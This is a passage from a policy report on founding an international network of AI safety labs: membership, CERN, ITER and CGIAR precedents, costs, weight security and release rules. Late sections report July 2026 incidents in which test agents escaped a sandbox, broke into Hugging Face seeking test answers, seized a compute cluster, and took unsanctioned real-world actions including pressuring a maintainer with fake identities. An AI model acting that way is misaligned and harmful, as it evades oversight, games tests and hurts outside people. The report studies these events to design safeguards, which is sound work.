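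They have often come late to such negotiations. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI. Five were Latin American, the rest were rich countries, and none was African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the relevant committee only in 2025, after the text was finished. Lack of interest doesn't explain this well, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the strictest rules for AI providers in the study.

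China has tried harder to involve poorer countries. Representatives of about 100 states have taken part in its group on building AI capacity, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A network that offered poorer countries only advice and monitoring would have trouble competing.

The network could let regional organizations such as the African Union choose representatives to vote on safety standards and on how the network distributes its benefits. The representatives wouldn't need access to secret methods to vote. A UN body could review the network's public reports and propose changes to the standards, but it shouldn't be able to direct the labs, because authoritarian governments would then share control of them.

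Bengio mentions medicine and help with the UN's development goals as possible benefits. The network could start closer to its own work by giving hospitals in poorer countries its software repairs at the same time as everyone else. Ho and colleagues warn that poor infrastructure and a lack of training can keep people from using AI even when they have access to it. The same is true of repairs, so the network should also pay for local technicians to install them.

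## Founding and paying for it: what CERN and other joint projects show

Once countries have agreed on members and voting rules, they still have to decide how much each will pay and set up a legal body that can receive the money, hire people and sign contracts. CERN is the obvious precedent, and its founders needed almost five years to get from the first proposal to a treaty in force. At that pace, a network started in January 2027 would not exist until late 2031. That is slow, given that Bengio thought in 2023 that the danger it is meant to guard against might be only a few years away.

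### How CERN began

After the Second World War, European physicists needed particle accelerators, large machines that drive particles to very high energies, but no European country was willing to pay for the best ones alone. Meanwhile, some politicians were looking for joint projects that would bring Western Europe together. Kowarski (1961), a physicist who led one of CERN's planning groups, describes how the physicists and politicians met in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*.

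In December 1949 the physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in a message to a conference in Lausanne. Six months later the American physicist Isidor Rabi put the idea of regional laboratories to UNESCO, the UN agency for science and culture, which agreed to support it. UNESCO had no money for a detailed study, so Italy, France and Belgium pledged about $10,000.

Pierre Auger, UNESCO's director of natural science, chose the scientists who would plan CERN himself and had them report to him, whereas governments usually appoint official experts at the start of such a project. The scientists worked out what to build, and what the planning would cost, months before government delegates met to negotiate. They suggested starting with a provisional organization that would last 12 to 18 months and cost $200,000 to $250,000. In February 1952, eleven governments signed an agreement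 to create it. Within three months, enough of them had ratified the agreement for it to take effect, because it committed them to so little.

The provisional CERN had no laboratory, and its senior staff worked part-time from seven countries. Twelve states signed the permanent convention on 1 July 1953, but it took effect only on 29 September 1954, after enough of them had ratified it. In the meantime, CERN's council moved staff to Geneva, hired an architect and started excavation in May 1954, all of which would have been wasted if ratification had failed. By the time the convention took effect, CERN had 120 staff and had spent about 3.7 million Swiss francs, less than 3% of its seven-year estimate of 130 million. It completed its large accelerator in November 1959, ten years after de Broglie's message.

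Kowarski thinks CERN got its head start because it had an ambitious and clearly defined goal, because scientists took part in all the planning, and because it began on a small scale before the legal work was finished. As one of the founders, he may be biased in his colleagues' favor, but the dates and sums support his last point. A network of AI safety labs could also start small. A frontier lab might cost about €30 billion over three years, and 3% of that, €900 million, would pay for a lot of work on countermeasures while lawyers finish a treaty.

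CERN's choice of subject also helped. Atomic energy attracted public money but also secrecy, so the founders chose high-energy physics, which was close enough to atomic energy to benefit from its prestige but far enough from uranium fission that governments didn't need to keep it secret. Bengio's network can't avoid secrecy this way, because attackers are interested in exactly what it would study. It could still begin with its least secret work, such as safety tests and software repairs.

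### Votes and contributions

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971, gives each member state up to two delegates and one vote on the governing council. According to Chatham House, one delegate represents the government and the other the country's scientists. Most decisions need a simple majority. Approving the budget and choosing a director-general need a two-thirds majority, and admitting a new member needs the consent of all existing members. The staff may not take instructions from any government.

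CERN's members pay in proportion to their net national income, averaged over the three latest years with available data. *Member States' Contributions* lists 25 members, which together pay 1.23 billion Swiss francs in 2026. Germany pays 20.4%, Britain 15.1%, France 13.0% and Italy 9.6%. Estonia pays 0.17% and has the same vote as Germany.

CERN's big contributors have some extra protection. According to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), a finance committee vote in June 2026 required a majority of the states voting and the support of states that pay at least 51% of the contributions. Germany, Britain, France and Italy pay 58%, so together they could have blocked approval. However, the committee only made a recommendation, and the council then decided by a simple majority of states.

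Several of CERN's lesser-known rules would suit Bengio's network. Members choose which programmes to join, pay only for those, and generally vote only on those. Under the same rules, a country in Bengio's network could fund software repairs without funding the training of frontier AI models. CERN's convention also allows several laboratories under one council, each with its own director-general, which is close to the umbrella organization Bengio described. CERN used this rule in the 1970s, when it ran two adjacent laboratories.

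CERN also makes latecomers pay a special contribution towards what earlier members have already built. Slovenia paid 4.1 million francs, in cash and in kind, when it became a member in June 2025 (Brouwer, 2026, *Annual Progress Report status for 2025*). This gives countries less reason to wait and let others take the early risk.

No member could leave CERN during the convention's first seven years. A similar rule would give the network a predictable income but could also keep a country in the network after it had stopped being a democracy. CERN's council can expel a member by a two-thirds vote, though only for failing to meet its obligations under the convention. Under the same rule, the network could expel such a country only if its treaty made democratic government an obligation.

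### Article II and Bengio's confidential labs

Article II of the convention states that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". It also requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

Bengio's network would clearly break the publication rule, because its labs would keep their defensive methods confidential. It is less clear whether the network would break the military rule. Bengio would rule out military dominance, but not cooperation with national-security agencies. Giving an army a tool to protect its computers would be work for a military requirement, even if the tool could do nothing else.

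CERN's rule against military work is also easier to enforce than Bengio's. An auditor can usually find out whether a project has a military customer, but applying Bengio's rule would mean judging what the customer intends to do with the result.

Governments therefore couldn't simply add Bengio's labs to CERN. They would have to amend the convention, which also limits CERN to nuclear and particle research. Every member state would have to accept the change in writing, so a separate treaty would be easier.

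Publication gives CERN's members results in return for their money and lets outsiders see that CERN isn't building weapons. The network would give up publication, so it would need other ways to do both, such as giving all its members the same access to results and letting outside inspectors into its data centres.

### ITER and the price of national shares

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The idea goes back to a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, but the members signed the agreement only in 2006. According to GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the European Union pays 45.46% of the construction cost. China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay 9.09% each.

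Most of these contributions are in kind. Each member sets up a domestic agency, which buys an assigned set of parts, usually from companies at home, and ships them to France. Members must deliver their parts whatever they cost. They also pay some cash to the central ITER Organization, which designs and assembles the reactor. This arrangement appeals to politicians because most of the money stays at home and local companies learn how to make advanced equipment.

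But it makes the total cost very hard to work out. The original estimate was about $5 billion. By 2010 it had risen to around €15 billion, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down, with caveats* reports a later estimate of €18 billion to €22 billion, or €44 billion if the other members' parts cost as much as the American ones. The ITER Organization called the €44 billion figure "highly inaccurate", partly because contracts cost much more in the United States.

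ITER tracks contributions in a virtual currency, the ITER unit of account. By the end of 2024, according to ITER Organization (2025), China had contributed parts worth 190,038 units and the United States parts worth 110,427, although both have the same share of the project.

ITER's schedule has slipped as badly as its budget. It was supposed to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2016. Under the current plan, it will start operating in 2034. The European Commission's *Mid-term progress report in accordance with Article 5b of the Council Decision* (2019) found that some parts were up to 45 months behind the 2010 schedule. One of the main reasons was immature designs that kept changing. The pandemic and faulty components caused further delays. The national shares therefore explain only part of the delay, and a single owner would probably have been late too.

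But when each country builds its own share, one country's delay can hold up the whole project. If a machine needs parts from seven members, and each has an independent 90% chance of delivering on time, the chance that everything arrives on time is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. According to GAO, the US Department of Energy couldn't commit to a cost or completion date for the American part of the project because both depended on an international schedule that it could only partly influence.

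As a partial remedy, ITER later created a reserve fund to pay the extra costs when the central organization changes a design after freezing it, which discourages late changes. The network could adopt a similar rule. If the umbrella organization tightened a security standard after a lab had finished its data centre, the organization would pay for the alterations.

In-kind contributions should work better for AI, because data centres don't have to fit together the way sections of a reactor do. If Canada's computers arrive late, Canadian researchers can use Germany's for a few months. Chatham House argues that an AI lab can expand faster than earlier scientific megaprojects because it can add chips and servers in modules.

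The network could therefore accept chips, buildings and electricity in kind, and ask for cash to fund anything all the labs depend on, such as the staff who monitor security. It should value in-kind contributions at the same prices in every country. Otherwise a country with expensive electricity would get more credit for running the same computer.

ITER has at least kept China, Russia and the United States as members. ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026) reports that the members expressed strong commitment to the project in June 2026.

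### CGIAR, a network of nonprofits

CGIAR, originally the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, is probably the closest structural precedent for Bengio's network. The World Bank and two UN agencies founded it in 1971 with a group of governments and foundations, about two years after donors began to discuss the idea. The founding was quick because four research centres already existed, in the Philippines, Mexico, Nigeria and Colombia. They needed a steadier source of money than the two American foundations that had built them up.

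Each centre was a separate nonprofit with its own board. CGIAR was an informal group without a treaty or a legal identity. Its members met to discuss what the centres needed, and a committee of scientists advised them on the research, but each donor decided which centres to support. Governments could join easily because they didn't have to hand their money to an organization they couldn't control.

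The same freedom later became a problem. By the early 2000s donors had tied more than half of the money to particular projects, so the centres spent more time competing for grants and had less money for their own priorities. In 2010 the donors created a common fund, although they can still earmark contributions. CGIAR's experience suggests that Bengio is right to want joint funding without separate conditions. The network could require members to put, say, 80% of their contributions into a common fund and let them choose projects for the rest.

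CGIAR also grew from four centres to 18 within about two decades, and then merged some of them. A new centre pleases its host country and its director, while few people gain from closing an old one. Similar growth in the AI network would waste money and also add risk, because an accident could start at any lab with powerful AI. To limit this growth, the network's treaty could require a four-fifths vote to open a lab.

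| | CERN | ITER | CGIAR | Bengio's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Intergovernmental organization under a treaty | Intergovernmental organization under a treaty | Informal donor group at first, with separate nonprofit centres | Nonprofit labs under an umbrella organization, legal form open |
| Founding time | Almost 5 years | About 21 years from the 1985 meeting to the signing | About 2 years | Unknown |
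| Funding | Mostly cash, scaled to national income | Mostly parts, in fixed national shares | Voluntary grants, partly pooled since 2010 | Mostly governments, negotiated jointly |
| Openness | Must publish | Members share the results | Shares seeds and research widely | Confidential, with exceptions |
| Sites | One main site, though the treaty allows more | One reactor, with parts from seven members | Four centres at first, 18 at the peak | Several labs |

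### Where the comparisons fail

Governments that pay for a particle accelerator get decades of research out of it. CERN still uses the one it completed in 1959 to feed particles into newer machines. Computers for AI fall behind much faster, so governments that pay for a frontier AI lab have to keep buying them. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4, released the year before, on the equivalent of 2,000 to 5,000 of the latest chips. By then Oracle was reportedly building a data centre with 200,000.

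CERN's founders also got help from their main rival, Brookhaven, a public laboratory in the United States where researchers had invented a better way to focus particle beams. One of the inventors supported CERN's plan to build a large machine, and Brookhaven took part in the conference that reviewed CERN's design. The leading AI companies have little reason to help a public competitor. Chatham House warns that some researchers might not want to work at a public lab that is behind the companies, and that safety researchers who moved there would be further from the systems they need to study.

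Getting the results first also matters more with AI labs than with CERN. If CERN discovers a particle, no member can keep the others from using the knowledge. But an AI tool that finds software flaws could earn a company billions or help an army break into an enemy's computers, so members are likely to quarrel over who gets it first. The founders should agree on access before the labs have any results. They could follow ITER, whose members all have full access to the results even though Europe pays five times as much as any other member.

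### What a frontier lab would cost

The Centre for Future Generations published its costing in 2024, for a European institution that would be able to compete with the leading companies by 2026. The plan is for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which contains two AI chips. Worked out from the think tank's assumptions, the costs over three years are:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
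| Chips | 200,000 × €65,000 | €13.0 billion |
| Connections between chips | 43% of the chip cost | €5.6 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 megawatts × €14 million | €6.6 billion |
| Electricity | 470 megawatts × 1.25 for cooling and other overhead × 80% use × 26,280 hours × €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | €0.9 billion |
| Staff | 3,000 people × €500,000 × 3 years | €4.5 billion |
| Other operations | Lump sum | €1.0 billion |
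| **Total** | | **€31.5 billion** |

The rows add up to slightly more than the total because of rounding. The think tank's own breakdown has a higher figure for electricity and a lower one for connections, but the same total.

About 80% of the money goes on chips, connections and buildings, and 14% on staff. Cutting salaries or negotiating a better price for electricity would therefore make little difference, so founders who want a much cheaper lab have to do without frontier training.

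If the lab replaced its chips and connections at the same price after the first three years and kept its buildings, the next three years would cost about €25 billion. The think tank points out that if the project failed, governments could recover some of the money by renting out the computers, but the rent would fall each year as newer chips came out.

### Splitting the bill

A cost of €31.5 billion over three years is €10.5 billion a year. If all 25 CERN members shared it according to CERN's 2026 contribution scale, Germany would pay about €2.1 billion a year and Estonia about €18 million. The 25 members together would pay roughly eight times what they pay for CERN.

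A smaller group would pay more per country. Suppose Germany, Britain, France, the Netherlands and Sweden founded the network and used the same scale. Their percentages at CERN add up to 56.06, so Germany's share would be 20.44 / 56.06, or about 36%. CERN's rules also allow a limit on any one member's share, and the table shows what a limit of 25% would do:

| Country | Share by income | Cost a year | Share with the limit | Cost a year with the limit |
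|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 36.5% | €3.83 billion | 25.0% | €2.63 billion |
| Britain | 26.9% | €2.82 billion | 25.0% | €2.63 billion |
| France | 23.1% | €2.43 billion | 25.0% | €2.63 billion |
| Netherlands | 9.0% | €0.95 billion | 16.7% | €1.75 billion |
| Sweden | 4.5% | €0.47 billion | 8.3% | €0.87 billion |

The limit makes the labs less dependent on Germany, but it nearly doubles what the Netherlands and Sweden pay. Adding another large member would be fairer. If Italy joined, for example, Germany's share by income would fall to 31%, and everyone else would also pay less. Adding Canada or Japan would have a similar effect, but neither is a member of CERN, so the founders would have to calculate their shares separately.

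These sums are large for science ministries but small next to what the companies spend. Germany's €3.83 billion would be about 14 times its contribution to CERN. After their first-quarter results, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, or about $2 billion a day (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). At $1.15 to the euro, the frontier lab's entire three-year budget would cover 18 days of that spending.

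The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the companies use much of their equipment to serve paying customers rather than to train new models. But it still shows that a public lab can't expect to win by spending more.

### Competing for researchers

The budget assumes average staff costs of €500,000 a year, which is far more than universities pay but may not be enough for the most sought-after people. The Centre for Future Generations noted in 2024 that companies such as Google DeepMind were offering top researchers millions of dollars in shares. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, enough to use up a small network's budget for the year. Meta disputed how common such offers were.

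The network could pay a minority of its staff much more than the rest. If 300 of the 3,000 people cost €2 million each, the yearly payroll would rise from €1.5 billion to €1.95 billion. That would increase payroll by 30% but add only about 4% to the total budget. A small countermeasures lab would find this much harder to afford because it spends most of its money on people.

A treaty would help the labs compete with companies on pay, because staff of international organizations usually pay no national income tax on their salaries. For someone who would otherwise pay 45% in tax, a tax-free €500,000 is worth as much as a company salary of about €900,000.

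Secrecy makes recruitment harder, because academics build their careers on publications, and a young researcher who spent five years on confidential work might have none to show a university afterwards. The labs could let people divide their time between secret and publishable projects, or arrange for universities to hold researchers' jobs open. CERN persuaded young scientists to leave secure jobs for Geneva before its treaty was in force, with only what Kowarski calls a "moral commitment" in return. But CERN could offer them work on one of the best machines in the world, whereas a countermeasures lab would have to attract people mainly through its mission.

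### What $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion a year would buy

The costing also gives a rough idea of what smaller budgets could do. At $1.15 to the euro, each employee costs about $575,000 a year. Everything else comes to about $52,000 a year per superchip, if the lab has to recover the cost within three years. The number of people and superchips then depends on how the labs divide their money. Here the share for staff falls from 60% to 40% and 15% as the budget grows:

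| Budget a year | Staff | Superchips | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | About 100 | About 770 | Safety tests and software repairs with existing models |
| $1 billion | About 700 | About 11,500 | The same on a much larger scale, plus training models for research |
| $10 billion | About 2,600 | About 163,000 | Frontier training |

With $100 million a year, three labs would have about 35 people each, enough to find and repair flaws in hospital software but not to train large models. The CAN$300 million that Canada and Germany awarded to Bengio's nonprofit LawZero would cover this budget for about two years.

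With $1 billion, somewhat less than CERN's budget, each of the three labs would have around 3,800 superchips of two chips each, which is more computing power than OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The labs could train models from scratch and study how misalignment develops, although the models would be years behind the companies' best. The labs would also have money to help hospitals and power companies install the repairs, which might protect more people than another round of research.

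With $10 billion, each lab would have about 54,000 superchips. The Centre for Future Generations thought in 2024 that 40,000 at one site would be enough to match the models that leading companies were then developing. But Abecassis and colleagues project that the computers for a single leading training run will cost more than $20 billion in 2028. Three labs that each bought such a system and replaced it after three years would spend more than $20 billion a year on computers alone.

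A budget of $10 billion would therefore probably pay for one frontier lab in 2028, but not for the three equally strong labs that Bengio's argument requires. Governments that spent it all on one lab would create the single point of failure the network is meant to prevent, while dividing it among three might leave all of them too weak to stop a rogue AI from a leading company. Founders who can raise $10 billion but not two or three times as much would do better to spend $1 billion a year on countermeasures and help pay for their use than to train frontier models.

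### Three ways to start

Founders can negotiate a treaty, have existing institutes sign a contract, or set up one nonprofit that others join later.

A treaty offers the most protection. CERN is a legal person in all its member states, and its members have promised not to influence the staff. Disputes between members can go to the International Court of Justice. Only governments can make some of the promises the network needs, such as not to stop a lab from sharing its results with a partner abroad.

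A founding treaty takes time and is hard to change afterwards. CERN made its financial rules easier to change by putting them in a separate protocol, which the council can amend by a two-thirds vote, while changes to the convention itself need every member's consent. The network could do the same with its security standards, which will have to change as AI does.

European governments could save time by founding a lab under existing EU treaties. In their blueprint for a European lab, Petropoulos and colleagues favour a Joint Undertaking, a type of body those treaties already allow. The EU set up its agency for ITER in this form in March 2007, about four months after the members signed the ITER agreement. The blueprint would also admit Britain, Switzerland and Canada, but they would be joining an organization that works under EU rules.

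Existing institutes, such as three universities or nonprofits in different countries, could have a contract ready in months. It would set out what they share, how quickly they report accidents, who owns the results and how a partner can leave, but it wouldn't bind their governments. If a ministry forbade its institute to send results abroad, the partners could at most sue the institute. A contract is therefore acceptable for safety tests and software repairs, but too weak for a lab that holds dangerous secrets or a frontier model.

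Starting with one nonprofit is the fastest option, especially if it already exists. CERN's founders considered a similar approach. Several experts wanted to build CERN around an existing national centre, and Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen was the favourite. The founders chose a new international laboratory instead, but kept the theoretical work in Copenhagen until Geneva had the buildings and equipment.

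The first lab in an AI network could dominate the others. Labs that join later may adopt its methods along with its mistakes, and they all depend on one country's laws. A nonprofit such as LawZero could still hire the first staff and manage the money, as long as its agreement with the governments sets a date for handing both over.

Most founders would do best to start with a contract among three institutes and a common fund of about $100 million a year, and to negotiate the treaty at the same time. The institutes could do useful work from the first year, and that work would show the negotiators which rules the labs need. No lab should train frontier models or hold the most dangerous secrets until the treaty is in force.

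The treaty also needs a rule for when it takes effect. CERN's convention required ratification by seven states that together paid at least 75% of the contributions, and Switzerland, the host, had to be one of them. If the five countries in the example used the 75% rule, either Germany or Britain could prevent the network from starting by not ratifying. With the 25% limit on contributions, neither could do so alone, because the other four would still pay 75%. Requiring every host country to ratify could give each host the same power, so with labs in three countries, the treaty should require only two of the hosts to ratify before work begins.

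## Keeping dangerous results and model weights secure

Bengio wants the labs to keep their defensive methods and any advances in AI capabilities inside the network, so that neither criminals nor a rogue AI can plan around the defences or build on the advances. He compares this to military secrecy, with a rogue AI as the opponent instead of another country. Three institutes working under a contract would have such secrets to protect within months, long before a treaty took effect.

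The argument for secrecy is stronger for capability advances than for defences. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have designed codes on the assumption that the enemy knows how they work and lacks only the key. A defence that works only while its design is secret is a poor one, because someone will eventually reveal the design. Programs that detect attacks are a harder case, since an attacker with a copy can privately test thousands of disguised attacks until one goes undetected. The labs should therefore assess how much each result would help an attacker before they classify it.

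### Do more sites mean more theft?

A network of labs in several countries gives thieves more buildings, employees and computers to target, so the chance that at least one lab is breached grows with the number of labs. The chance of an accident grows too, but theft is harder to put right. If every lab holds the same model weights, a thief can steal them by breaking into only the worst-protected lab, and the other labs can't get the stolen copy back.

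Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND devised a widely used scale for how well a lab protects its weights. It has five security levels, from SL-1 to SL-5, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, estimated how long AI companies would need to reach the upper three. The table combines their estimates with the definitions in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025):

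| Level | Attacks the lab can probably stop | Time to reach it | If work starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL-1 | Amateur attempts | No estimate | |
| SL-2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | No estimate | |
| SL-3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | About 1 year | Early 2028 |
| SL-4 | Most standard operations by the most capable hacking organizations, such as intelligence services | 2 to 3 years | 2029 or early 2030 |
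| SL-5 | Most of those organizations' top-priority operations | At least 5 years, with government help | 2032 or later |

The dates are rough. A new lab can design its buildings for security from the start, but it also has to find a security team. Gekker and two co-authors work for a company that sells security services to AI developers, so they would gain from more security spending. The paper discloses this, and RAND's outside reviewers knew about it when they checked the recommendations.

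The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group of engineers and security experts, wants frontier labs to be able to reach SL-5 sooner, by 2028 or 2029 (*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026). A lab would make the slow preparations early so that it could move to SL-5 within six months of deciding to. This approach makes sense for the network too. Staff can tighten access rules quickly, whereas securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

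The companies also need much better security. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights, guessed that most frontier labs were between SL-2 and SL-3. No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but that is only mildly reassuring, because a company might not notice a theft or might not admit to one.

The levels are most useful for deciding what a lab may hold. SL-3 seems enough for a lab that repairs software with models anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from the weights. A frontier model built to defeat rogue AI would be a top-priority target for several intelligence services, so it calls for SL-5. Gekker and colleagues' estimate implies that a network starting in 2027 shouldn't have such a model before 2032. Founders who want one earlier would have to accept a serious risk that it will be stolen.

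A lab can also slow thieves down. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. The time to copy them out depends on the lab's outgoing connection:

- At 10 gigabits a second: 8 × 10¹² / 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes
- At 1 megabit a second: 8 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

A public lab without customers can use a slow network connection, so that covertly stealing its model weights would take longer. This is one of the few security advantages it has over a company, which needs a fast connection to serve millions of customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a way to check a model's output for signs of theft, also with the aim of making covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

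None of these measures stops an employee from carrying data out on a disk. Gekker and colleagues mention North Korean agents who used stolen identities to get IT jobs in the United States, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit. They recommend government background checks for people in sensitive posts, and giving each person only the information their job requires. Several countries would have to agree on one standard for these checks, or a spy could apply to the lab with the loosest one.

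The best reply to the objection about many sites is that each lab can keep the weights of its own models to itself. The labs can stay about equally strong largely by sharing findings and methods, without copying everything to every site. A theft would then expose one model instead of all of them, though even one may be dangerous.

### Getting access to companies' models

Labs that don't train frontier models have to study models built by companies that may not want to share them. Ho and colleagues point out that much of the research needs only query access (sending a model questions and receiving answers) or the weights of an older model.

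Testers can learn more about a model than ordinary query access allows without holding its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, can have a company switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes this as a way to find out what a model can do at its most capable. The company keeps the weights, so a thief at AISI couldn't copy them. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) uses "third-party evaluation" to mean tests by any organization separate from the developer, and the network's labs could apply for access on that basis.

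| Research | Access needed | Where to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Developing tests, provoking misbehaviour | Queries, as for any customer | At the lab |
| Measuring the most dangerous abilities | Queries with the company's filters off | At the lab, on a closed computer network |
| Studying how models work inside | Weights of an older or public model | At the lab |
| Checking the newest model for hidden faults | Weights of that model | On the company's premises |

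Ho and colleagues suggest further protections for the companies. The project could split up sensitive information so that no visitor sees all of it, restrict its membership, and review results internally before releasing them. Safety researchers at the companies could also hold part-time posts in the project, which would keep them close to the newest systems. The network would have to limit what a company may delete from a report. A company could reasonably delete a detail of the model's design, but not the finding that the model is dangerous.

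Companies might still refuse to give the labs access. Chatham House doubts that their voluntary promises of access will mean much without legal requirements, and cites the aerospace industry, where safety rules require firms to share information. A network of middle powers can't impose such a rule on an American company in the United States, but its members could make access a condition of selling the model in their own countries. Until then, the labs should plan on having only query access and older weights.

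### What secrecy costs the research

Academics find many of their mistakes because strangers read their papers. To see how much a secret lab loses, suppose that a new method has a hidden flaw and that each specialist who studies it has a 10% chance of noticing. The chance that somebody notices is then:

- With 5 specialists at one lab: 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%
- With 22 specialists across the network: 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%
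- With 50 readers of a public paper: 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

The real numbers would be lower, since people with similar training overlook similar things, so a few reviewers from outside the network would be especially valuable. The labs could also publish a problem without their solution, or invite trusted outsiders to attack a defence without explaining how it works. These measures would recover some of the benefits of publication, but probably not all.

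Overly strict security rules can put off academics who need to publish and, as Gekker and colleagues warn, slow research. Firm deadlines for security reviews of papers, for example 30 days, would help researchers plan around the wait.

Clem Delangue heads Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a statement published by OpenAI (2026), he said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His business depends on open models, so he isn't neutral, but he had just dealt with one such company's failure when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

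### Two tests that went wrong in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the agents found a way out through shared software and used it to exchange messages. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

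According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. OpenAI had also left out the safeguards it uses for customers. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to compromise other systems fell more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

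OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident. One team had also seen unauthorized messages and internet use in late May, yet the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand what was happening. A network that tells each person only what their job requires could easily make the same mistake.

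AISI's incident happened later that month, from 25 to 28 July. AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the companies' filters off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused.

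AISI found no resulting harm to anyone, and it stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert. It admits the margin was sometimes narrow. Errors in the instructions made some tasks look impossible without breaking the rules, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were sound. It isn't clear when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

At AISI's rate of 10 in 122, a lab that did 1,000 such runs a year would have about 80 with unsanctioned actions. This figure is only illustrative, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. But AISI is a public body whose whole purpose is safety, so public ownership and good intentions aren't enough to prevent such actions. Using companies' models to search for software flaws is still much safer than training a frontier model, but it carries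 some risk.

A public lab could adopt these rules before its first test:

- Agents have no internet access unless somebody has justified it in writing. Staff copy in the software they need beforehand.
- A person checks that each task has a permitted solution, and agents can report a task as broken without losing marks.
- Monitoring software watches every run as it happens and can stop it.
- Any member of the duty team may stop a run, but restarting one takes a second person's approval.
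- Staff wipe everything an agent leaves behind before the next run.
- The lab tells the people affected and the other labs about an accident immediately.

OpenAI and AISI have since adopted parts of this. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. AISI is adding live monitoring and treats internet access as needing justification. Such rules take time and money, and they may also make tests less realistic because human attackers have internet access. The lab can recover some realism by building copies of the websites and services an attacker would use.

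Outside reviewers should choose for themselves what to examine. OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse its incident, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes two events in OpenAI's own timeline, the agents' first message on 12 May and their takeover of one of the company's computing clusters on 19 July.

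### A release rule with three tiers

The network needs a rule that is quick to apply and doesn't keep results secret out of habit. Three tiers would be enough:

| Tier | Who has access | What belongs there | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Anything that helps defenders clearly more than attackers | None, since nobody can undo publication |
| Network only | Staff who need it at all the labs, and agencies that put defences in place | Defences that an attacker could plan around, and tools that attackers could use | Every 6 months |
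| One site only | A named list of people at one lab, and visiting reviewers | Weights of dangerous models, and major advances in capability | Every 3 months |

A panel of three people would assign each result to a tier within 30 days, and the result would stay at the lab that produced it until then. The panel would consist of one member from that lab, one from another lab, and a security specialist appointed by the umbrella organization. Publication would need all three votes because it is irreversible. At each review, the result would move down one tier unless two members voted to keep the restriction. A single member could therefore delay publication but not prevent it forever. Model weights are the exception, and should leave a site only if the network's board approves.

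Researchers could appeal to the board, and legislators who oversee the network could see the full list of restricted results. Accident reports should always be shared with other sites, even if the panel removes some technical details.

The panel also needs a test for whether secrecy does any good. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists useful questions for anyone who wants to restrict a model. They cover who the restriction would affect, how else each of those groups could get something similar, how much the model would add to what they can already do, and which protections could be in place by when.

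A simple version compares how long it will be until attackers have an equivalent anyway with how long defenders need to prepare while the result is secret. If attackers would have an equivalent in nine months and defenders need three, the network should keep the result secret for three months and then publish it. If attackers would have one in a month and defenders need six, secrecy protects people for only a month and then mostly hinders defenders outside the network, so the panel should publish early if that would speed up the defence.

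Nobody has measured either period well, so the panel will have to guess. It should write down its estimates and check them at each review. If attackers keep getting equivalents sooner than expected, the panel is restricting too much.

### A safety test, a flaw finder and a training method

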